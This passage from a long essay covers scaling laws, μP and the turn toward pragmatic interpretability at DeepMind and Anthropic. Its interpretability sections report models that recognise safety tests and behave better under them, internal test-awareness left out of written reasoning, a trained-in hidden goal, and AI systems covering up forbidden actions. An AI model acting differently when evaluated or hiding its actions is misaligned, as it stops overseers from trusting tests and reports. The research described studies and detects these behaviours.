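*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, doubling the number of weights cuts the second term by about 21%.

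Both improvements cost computing power. For each token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per weight per token:

compute ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a smaller model than DeepMind's existing Gopher, on far more text with about the same computing power. The loss figures in the table come from the formula with the corrected constants. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

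| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

On a fixed budget, 1% more weights means about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by about a% and raises the data term by about b%. The split between weights and text is therefore best when a times the size term equals b times the data term. For Chinchilla, both products are about 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so it had too many weights and too little text.

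Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test and, at a quarter of the size, was much cheaper to run. Some of the gain may have come from DeepMind's other changes, which included a better training algorithm and more precisely stored weights. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two large runs to compare. Their rule of about 20 tokens per weight minimises the cost of training but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers now train some small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to use.

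### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Gopher was too large partly because developers were following an earlier scaling law from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large but not quite double the training text. DeepMind found a power of about 0.5, which means increasing both about 3.2 times. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, but DeepMind estimated that a model of that size needed around 4 trillion.

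Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs stopped before the rate had come down. This made training on less text look worse than it was. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by imitating OpenAI's procedure and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs.

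| Procedure | Power of compute |
|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's original | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also tuning the training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

OpenAI had left the last layer out of its count, which hardly matters in a large model, but that layer accounts for most of the arithmetic in a very small one. The warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises from zero, was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. This made it look as if larger models needed hardly any more text than small ones. When the team gave each run its own schedule for lowering the learning rate, as DeepMind had recommended, the power fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. The team reached 0.50 without lowering the rate at all, so DeepMind's explanation was wrong.

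Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to OpenAI leaving some weights out of its count. When they left the same weights out of DeepMind's formula and applied it to models as small as OpenAI's, they got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. The two accounts differ partly because they start from different figures. OpenAI's raw result was 0.88, which it corrected for batch size to get the 0.73 that Pearce and Song set out to explain.

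Developers could use DeepMind's rule without knowing why OpenAI's had failed. As far as Porian and colleagues knew, DeepMind's mistaken explanation was the only one published for two years. The question mattered because, according to Pearce and Song, the original error led to "vast amounts of compute" being used inefficiently.

### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Engineers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training a model. They used to guess a large model's hyperparameters from smaller models, but this often failed because the best learning rate depends on the network's width, the number of units in a layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) increased the width of an image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed about tenfold. The widest network trained very badly at the narrowest network's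 best rate.

A learning rate that suits a narrow network changes the output of a wide one far too much, because of how each unit adds up the signals it receives from the layer below. The weights start out random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A hundred random contributions of size 1 typically add up to about 10, and 10,000 of them to about 100. Engineers allow for this by starting wider networks with smaller weights. But a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. A hundred changes of size 1 add up to 100, and 10,000 of them to 10,000.

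Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would stop this, but the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, would then learn hardly anything. That layer changes by about the same amount at each step whatever the network's width. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, therefore treats the layers differently. With Adam, a common training algorithm, engineers reduce the learning rate of the middle and output layers in proportion to the width, leave the first layer's rate alone, and start the output layer with smaller weights. If they widen a network from 256 to 4,096, they divide the middle layers' rate by 16. Every layer then learns at a similar pace at any width, so engineers can tune a small model and use its settings in a large one.

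Yang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to the large one. All the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. Tuning the large model directly would have been too expensive, because it would have meant training it again for every combination of settings. The finished model did better overall than the original GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

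That comparison has two flaws. The team trained its model at higher numerical precision than the original, because training kept breaking down otherwise. They also retrained the original, but gave it the wrong form of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. A smaller test on translation was fairer. With the same amount of computing, the team could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times, and searching on the narrow model found better settings more reliably. Copying settings from the narrow model to the full one without μP made training fail completely.

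The method does not work well for settings meant to stop a model memorising its training data. Its theory covers changes in width, so Yang's team had only experiments to support transfer to deeper models.

### Prediction and explanation

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform but does not explain why. Kaplan and colleagues compared theirs to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. They hoped somebody would find an equivalent of statistical mechanics for scaling laws. Statistical mechanics derives laws like the ideal gas law from the motion of molecules.

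DeepMind had theoretical reasons for dividing the loss into three terms, but the fitted values of a and b were nearer a third, whereas theory for simpler cases suggested about a half. The value of E was also chosen to fit the data, at 1.69 in DeepMind's analysis and 1.82 in the corrected one, rather than derived from general principles as Carnot's limit for heat engines is.

Theorists have explained scaling laws in models much simpler than GPT-3. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. They derived its scaling law from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare, and their predictions closely matched experiments on real text. But they write that explanations from first principles remain limited "even in simple settings".

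μP goes further, because it explains why width affects the best learning rate and derives a remedy from that explanation. It also came out of earlier mathematical work on infinitely wide networks, and Yang and colleagues called it the first major practical payoff of that work. But they could not explain why it is so useful at ordinary widths. The small model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, yet still perform worse, or there would be no point in training the large one. They left this puzzle to others.

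The Cornish mine managers measured their engines carefully because coal was expensive, even though they had no theory of heat. Companies have a similar reason to measure because training models is expensive, but they have no obvious reason to go further once their predictions are good enough.

### Secrecy after 2022

OpenAI and DeepMind published these scaling laws in detail, and DeepMind also listed Chinchilla's layers, widths and learning rate. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, computing power, data and training method from the technical report, citing competition and safety. In the same report, OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Two months later, Google confirmed in its PaLM 2 report that size and data should grow together, but kept the model's size secret. Other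 companies were more open, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its own scaling study in 2024. Porian and colleagues drew on that study's method for choosing hyperparameters.

Even DeepMind had not published the losses of its 400 models. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. They found that DeepMind's published constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla had used 20. Margins of error as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead researchers then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The mistake had lasted two years, during which theorists had taken an interest in the faulty constants.

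If companies understand more than they publish, the problem is secrecy rather than suppression. But we should not credit them with explanations that nobody outside can see. GPT-4's report is evidence that OpenAI could predict the model's loss, which is possible without knowing why the scaling law holds. The error in the published constants also shows that even a capable team can make mistakes, which outsiders can catch only when they have something to check. Secrecy may itself suppress outside research if it denies outsiders access to large training runs.

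### The state of theory in 2026

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way, and gave five lines of evidence. They call it "learning mechanics" because, like mechanics in physics, it would describe how a system moves, in this case how weights change during training.

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks without the nonlinear steps between layers, for example, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first.
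2. Networks are easier to analyse when theorists treat them as infinitely wide. Depending on how the output is scaled, training then either hardly changes the features inside the network or reshapes them. μP belongs to the second case.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Besides scaling laws, there is one for sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss landscape. When a network trains on all its data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays near there. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 20. In a simple bowl curved more sharply than that, every step would overshoot the bottom by more than the last.
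4. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as they did with width and the learning rate.
5. Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures.

The evidence from scaling laws and μP is the most convincing, because developers already use both. The other lines of evidence show that parts of the subject can be analysed, but the solvable networks leave out much of what real networks do, and how similar two networks look inside depends on how researchers compare them.

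Simon and colleagues admit that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that engineers found most training methods by trial and error. Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, said when announcing the paper that the field trains models largely by "intuition, folklore, trial and error, and increasing scale". Simon and colleagues also write that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law, and that no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings.

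Some sceptics say that if a theory existed, someone would have found it after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, has given theorists much more to study, and has attracted people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. This is direct testimony that a technique's success draws people to study why it works, though Simon and colleagues hope to supply the explanation themselves. They answer the objection that large language models are too complicated by saying that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, as μP already is.

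They agree with critics that a theory of data is also needed. Others object that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that such a theory is too detailed to describe it. They reply that researchers will need to study networks at several levels, much as physics, biology and psychology all contribute to the study of people.

Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think it more likely that scientists will find it with AI's help, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The second point is stronger, because they give no evidence for the first.

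Their advice to newcomers suggests that the incentives behind the alchemy dispute remain. They warn that scientists feel pressure to add some engineering benefit to a paper, and that conferences reward technical complexity over simple insight.

### The four questions

Developers have used scaling laws to choose the size of language models since 2020, but nobody can yet derive the laws' exponents for a realistic model. Engineers had also tuned learning rates by trial and error for decades before maximal update parametrization (μP).

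Both methods could have been discovered earlier. Researchers had reported power laws linking performance to the amount of data by 2001, and the mathematics of random and coordinated sums is much older than neural networks. But engineers could tune small networks directly, so they had little reason to work out the effect of width.

Success brought funding to this research, and there is no sign in this case that it drew researchers away. But the funding went mostly to prediction, and the explanation of OpenAI's error came largely from university researchers. They also had fewer resources, and the largest model in Porian's study had about 900 million weights, compared with 16 billion in DeepMind's. The mistaken explanation of why OpenAI's law failed seems to have lasted through neglect, since developers already had a better rule.

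These questions arose because of cost, while larger models were still getting better, so the stall that Mokyr's account would predict had not happened. μP supports his claim that understanding a technique makes it easier to improve, because it let engineers tune models that would otherwise have been too expensive to tune. Chinchilla is weaker support, because DeepMind got a better model at a quarter of the size from measurements alone.

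## Interpretability research inside AI companies

Scaling laws let researchers predict how well a network will perform without studying its internal mechanisms. Interpretability researchers study those mechanisms, and some of the best-known teams work for companies that build the networks. For years, two of those teams pursued ambitious interpretability, which tries to explain a network's mechanisms as completely as possible. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned to pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever internal evidence helps with a specific problem. The team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a similar change a year later.

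### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* points out that researchers who study neural networks, unlike brain scientists, can record every neuron's activation at once, silence or stimulate any neuron, and try any input they like. A neuron here is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it produces.

Anthropic (2023) described the plan as breaking a network into parts that are easier to understand than the whole, then working out how the parts interact. A feature is a part that stands for something recognisable, such as a dog's ear or a city's name. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out part of the computation.

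Neurons were the obvious place to start, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

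A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those patterns. It turns the first network's activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Training minimises this sum:

rebuilding error + λ × (total of the feature strengths)

λ sets how heavily the total counts. Suppose two neurons encode three concepts. Concept A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0, 1), and C produces (0.7, 0.7). If a researcher records (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could represent it as A and B together, each at strength 0.7, for a total of 1.4, or as C alone at strength 1, for a total of 1. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the second term favours C because its total is lower. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another AI model still has to look at the inputs that activate each one and decide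 what it stands for.

### What the autoencoders had found by 2025

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study why language models make up facts. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how they stumbled on some features that were active when the text named something the model knew facts about, and others that were active when the text named something it did not know about. They guessed that the model has an internal signal for whether it recognises a name, and tested this by changing the strength of the features while the model was answering. Changing it in one direction made the model invent answers where it would normally have said that it did not know, and changing it in the other made the model say it did not know the answers to simple questions.

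The second step matters most because it shows that the signal affects the answer rather than merely accompanying it. The finding covers only one part of the process and does not explain how the model stores facts or how it identifies a name as familiar.

By 2025 researchers had also used the tool to find a hidden goal that others had deliberately trained into a model, and to detect models planning part of an answer before writing it. It worked on the largest models as well as on small ones, but there were two serious doubts about it.

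The first was how much the autoencoders missed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one place in a language model, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is rough, and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, replied that the right curve for converting loss into computing power is hard to find. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last small reductions in loss take the most computing power.

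The other doubt was whether the features were real. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This counts against findings that rest only on how sensible a feature looks, but it does not refute the finding about familiar names, which passed a test on the model's behaviour.

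### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 DeepMind's team published a direct comparison of methods for recognising harmful requests in messages to a chatbot, including kinds of message missing from the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, about the simplest method available. It multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total is high enough.

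The probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar messages. The team had expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should depend less on accidents in the training data. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar messages. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half of the gap. A probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than one fitted to the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task needed.

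Google DeepMind reports similarly poor results in getting models to forget unwanted knowledge. The team regretted spending the first half of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, since nobody knew how small an error would be small enough. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers do not know what they are looking for, but that simpler methods are better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind. This distinction fits both the failures and the successes.

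The team concluded that the results did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into the tool, though it did not call the tool useless. Others continued to work on it, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new kind of sparse autoencoder developed in the company's fellowship programme.

### From explaining networks to solving problems

DeepMind's new approach starts from a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when somebody tests them. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try the easiest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to decide within about two weeks whether a line of work is promising, and then to confirm any insight with an objective test.

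Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic took one prompt that implied a test and another that implied a real conversation, and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first to get a steering vector. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations during the tests partly suppressed the recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, which didn't require anyone to understand how the model recognises a test.

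*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, but now prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science on how models reason and generalise, but often at a coarser level than individual features and circuits.

One newer method is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found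 cases in which the model's internal activity suggested it thought it was being tested, although its written reasoning never mentioned a test.

### Commercial pressure, urgency or disappointment

Disappointing results are the best-documented reason for the change. DeepMind's team says it was disappointed with progress on the ambitious programme, both in its own work and in other people's. It lists several obstacles. The rebuilding error shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading result. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, and most existing methods handle both poorly. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, whereas translating activations into text is going well. The timing also supports this explanation,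 because DeepMind published its negative results nine months before it announced the change of aim.

Both teams also say the work is urgent. DeepMind's researchers think AI that matches people at most tasks could arrive within two to five years, and they especially value work that would be useful by then. Lindsey's reasons are more immediate. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar loss of visibility in GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

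A researcher who expects a danger in five years has good reason to prefer work with quick returns, since an explanation that arrives in fifteen would be of little use against it. The same choice would make sense at a charity or a university, where profit is not the motive. The wartime emergency that took physicists away from basic research is a closer parallel than any commercial product. Slower research is neglected whether the motive is urgency or profit.

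There is less direct evidence of commercial pressure. Neither team's stated reasons concern revenue, though a team would be unlikely to admit a commercial motive in a public announcement. The companies' internal budgets would be better evidence, but they are private. The teams' choice of work fits a concern for safety, since the steering vector made a model look worse in its own safety test, which would not obviously help to sell it. Commercial interest can also favour interpretability research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision.

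Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate, however. A company that sells a model needs to investigate its failures both to retain customers and to protect them, and Lindsey includes clear public communication about the causes of misbehaviour among the team's tasks. Commercial demand also contributes to the urgency, because it has led companies to build more capable models and deploy them quickly. Researchers who might otherwise study how networks work in general now work on those models' failures. If so, the models' success has indirectly drawn effort away from a full explanation of how they work.

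### Does judging by results drive out understanding?

Critics of the change worry more about the effects of requiring researchers to show results on a task than about motives. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay by a blogger named Yogesh, imagines two scoreboards. One records whether researchers learned something true about how a model works, and the other records whether they improved a measurement such as the rate of deception. The pragmatic approach is supposed to keep both, but the essay predicts that the second will take over because an improved number is easier to recognise than an insight. Work on a network's internals is slow and costly, yet it must compete with methods that skip the internals. Projects would then survive by beating those methods, whether or not anyone learned anything.

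The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Their developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the description may include things the activation does not contain. A description could therefore help catch a problem without explaining how the model produced it. The critic sees this as a failure of understanding, and possibly of safety too if the description is false. The developers checked their case studies with independent methods, which partly answers the safety objection but not the one about understanding.

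A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people who must say in advance how their work will help within ten years tend not to make important discoveries, because those usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people can reduce the risks from AI a good deal without a deep theory of intelligence. The example of Newton is also selective, since we do not hear about the curious people who found nothing.

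DeepMind responds that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A simple prediction can also be a test, since researchers who think they know why a model behaves in some way should be able to name a small change to the prompt that would stop it. This is a good response to the charge that tasks and understanding are opposed. It is less convincing on the worry about time, because some explanations, such as Carnot's, need years rather than two weeks before they can predict anything.

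Lindsey's practice gives the critics some support. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" in a chatbot is. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the Assistant. They turned this into a measurable task only afterwards. DeepMind's team thinks that starting with the task might have led nowhere. The team adds that Lindsey's group can explore this way because it sees new models and private training data before almost anyone else.

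DeepMind's team called ambitious work "one bet among several" and said they could not rule out that it would succeed with more time. They did not ask everyone to stop doing it, but they proposed judging it by its practical results as well, which the critics reject. The broader field also has support well beyond the companies that sell models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from universities and non-profit groups as well as staff of Anthropic and DeepMind. Simon and colleagues' proposed theory of deep learning would study the same networks in a different way.

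### Were single neurons dropped too early?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had taken a wrong turn years before either team changed its aim. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, says researchers misread it. If networks are not tangled, nobody needs a sparse autoencoder to untangle them, and its failures are weak evidence about whether people can understand a network.

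Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones to save space. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

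Cammarata thinks that much of what still looks like a mixture of unrelated ideas in language models comes from neurons extending from one idea to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated.

In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The figures come from different models and use different standards, and Cammarata admits that the new estimate depends on what counts as one job rather than two.

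*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested some of this more carefully on a newer model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sections raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy.

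Outsiders soon tried the first test on other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs for a given word or word fragment to keep the model's loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could read 286,000 of them for each word, which is a problem for a complete explanation. This does not affect the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

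In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's site, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a conclusion similar to Cammarata's by a different method. They examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two apparently unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but that those neurons generally represent related ideas.

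In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had at DeepMind. But using neurons requires no extra training, and adjusting them changes a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

If Cammarata is right, researchers gave up on neurons too readily. There was some evidence of this at the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of neurons with a single meaning, as well as examples of superposition. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* had already reported that changing one part of the network's design raised the share of neurons with an easily found explanation from 35% to 60%, although the change may have hidden other features. InceptionV1 is a small network, so somebody could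 probably have retrained it years earlier. Describing neurons in large language models would probably have been harder to do earlier, because Tigges and colleagues relied on AI agents that did not exist in 2023.

Most researchers moved away from studying neurons because they had a convincing theory that neurons were the wrong parts to study, and then a promising tool built on that theory. Commercial success does not explain the change. A neat correlation similarly misled researchers who studied anaesthetics. A few people kept working on neurons throughout.

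### Who pays for interpretability

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, estimated that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. His estimate is rough and does not include how many of them want a complete explanation. In the same introduction, he reported that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the programme "probably dead". With that much growth, though, the number of people doing ambitious work could have risen even as its share of the field fell.

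Investors have also begun to fund this research. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes Goodfire's business as understanding, auditing and editing neural networks, including a model of DNA. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

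The most optimistic recent case for understanding whole networks came from a commercial company, Goodfire, which fits poorly with the idea that commerce favours only quick results. The case also calls for caution, because Goodfire benefits if people believe that networks are easy to interpret. The company has also changed its methods. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a tool for controlling a language model through its features, and the company had withdrawn the tool by February 2026.

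Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort answers the wrong question. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that people should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation, and that companies pass these over because secrecy is profitable. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found a short set of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The rules predict another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

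Rudin's argument is strong for decisions based on tables of records, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. But no model simple enough to fit on an index card can write an essay or a computer program. DeepMind's team sees some progress towards networks designed to be understandable, but no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace the largest models. Profit therefore can't be the only reason that opaque models became dominant for language.

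### The four questions

Neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, and fourteen years later nobody can fully explain how a large one produces its output. Researchers have explained individual steps, such as how a network marks a name as familiar.

Researchers always had the necessary instruments, but they lacked a reliable way to tell a real explanation from a merely plausible one, and enough labour to examine millions of neurons. AI agents now help to supply that labour. Research is also limited by access. Outsiders can study open models such as Qwen and Gemma, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on models with unpublished designs.

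Both teams' announcements describe a case of crowding out. But poor results would have justified reassigning some of those researchers anyway, and the success of AI also drew most of them to the field. Public and charitable grants could sustain longer-term, more speculative work, though they would not give researchers access to the newest models.

Failures led researchers back to some questions. Anthropic's researchers examined the internals of Sonnet 4.5 because a safety test had stopped working, as one would expect from Mokyr's account, and a very partial understanding was enough to repair the test. The question about neurons was reopened for a different reason, when someone who had helped to close it looked again with better tools. Neither case shows how useful a complete explanation would be, because nobody has one to try.

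## What happened to AI research as industry money grew

Several groups have studied industry's influence on AI research using databases that list who wrote each paper, where the authors worked and who cited it. Researchers have published well over a million AI papers since the deep learning boom began in 2012. These records are better evidence of what industry money has done to the field as a whole than the changed aims of two interpretability teams, which are too small a sample to show it.

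### Share and amount

Most of their results are shares, which are easy to misread. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while the share devoted to explaining something falls from 20% to 5%. The number of explanatory papers still rises from 200 to 500. A falling share alone therefore doesn't establish that research was lost, which is what crowding out means.

Practical success may have suppressed explanatory research even if the amount of that research rose. Without the boom, the field might have produced still more explanatory papers, perhaps 800. The field may also have invented techniques faster than anyone could study them, so each one now gets less attention than before.

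Annual AI publications grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Among the 2024 papers with known author affiliations, universities produced 68% and companies 11.5%. Even leaving out the 39% of papers with no known country, universities published about 107,000 papers in 2024, more than the whole field did in 2013. Industry has evidently not shrunk academic AI research. These figures don't show how much of that research is explanatory, and hardly any of the studies below count explanatory papers directly.

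### Where the researchers went

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, a Slashdot repost of a Financial Times report, adds that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006.

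The share of PhDs who did not go to industry therefore fell from 79% to about 30%. But if universities trained 2.6 times as many AI PhDs in 2020 as in 2004, the number outside industry did not fall. Similarly, the figure for professors is relative to 2006, so it does not show how many left. Losing a professor probably does more damage than losing a graduate, though, because the professor would have trained others.

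The trend has since reversed. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a blog post about the AI Index, gives the shares for 2022 and 2024 and reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between those years. The table converts the shares to numbers of graduates, with the 2022 total set at 100.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs | 100 | 122 |
| Share going to industry | 77% | 63% |
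| Number going to industry | 77 | 77 |
| Number going to academia | at most 23 | 39 |

On these figures, the number of new PhDs going to industry stayed flat and the share fell by 14 points, although Stanford HAI's own summary says the share stayed flat. Two years is a short period, and companies may have wanted fewer new PhDs. Still, it is hard to argue that industry was depriving universities of new researchers when the number who stayed rose by more than half.

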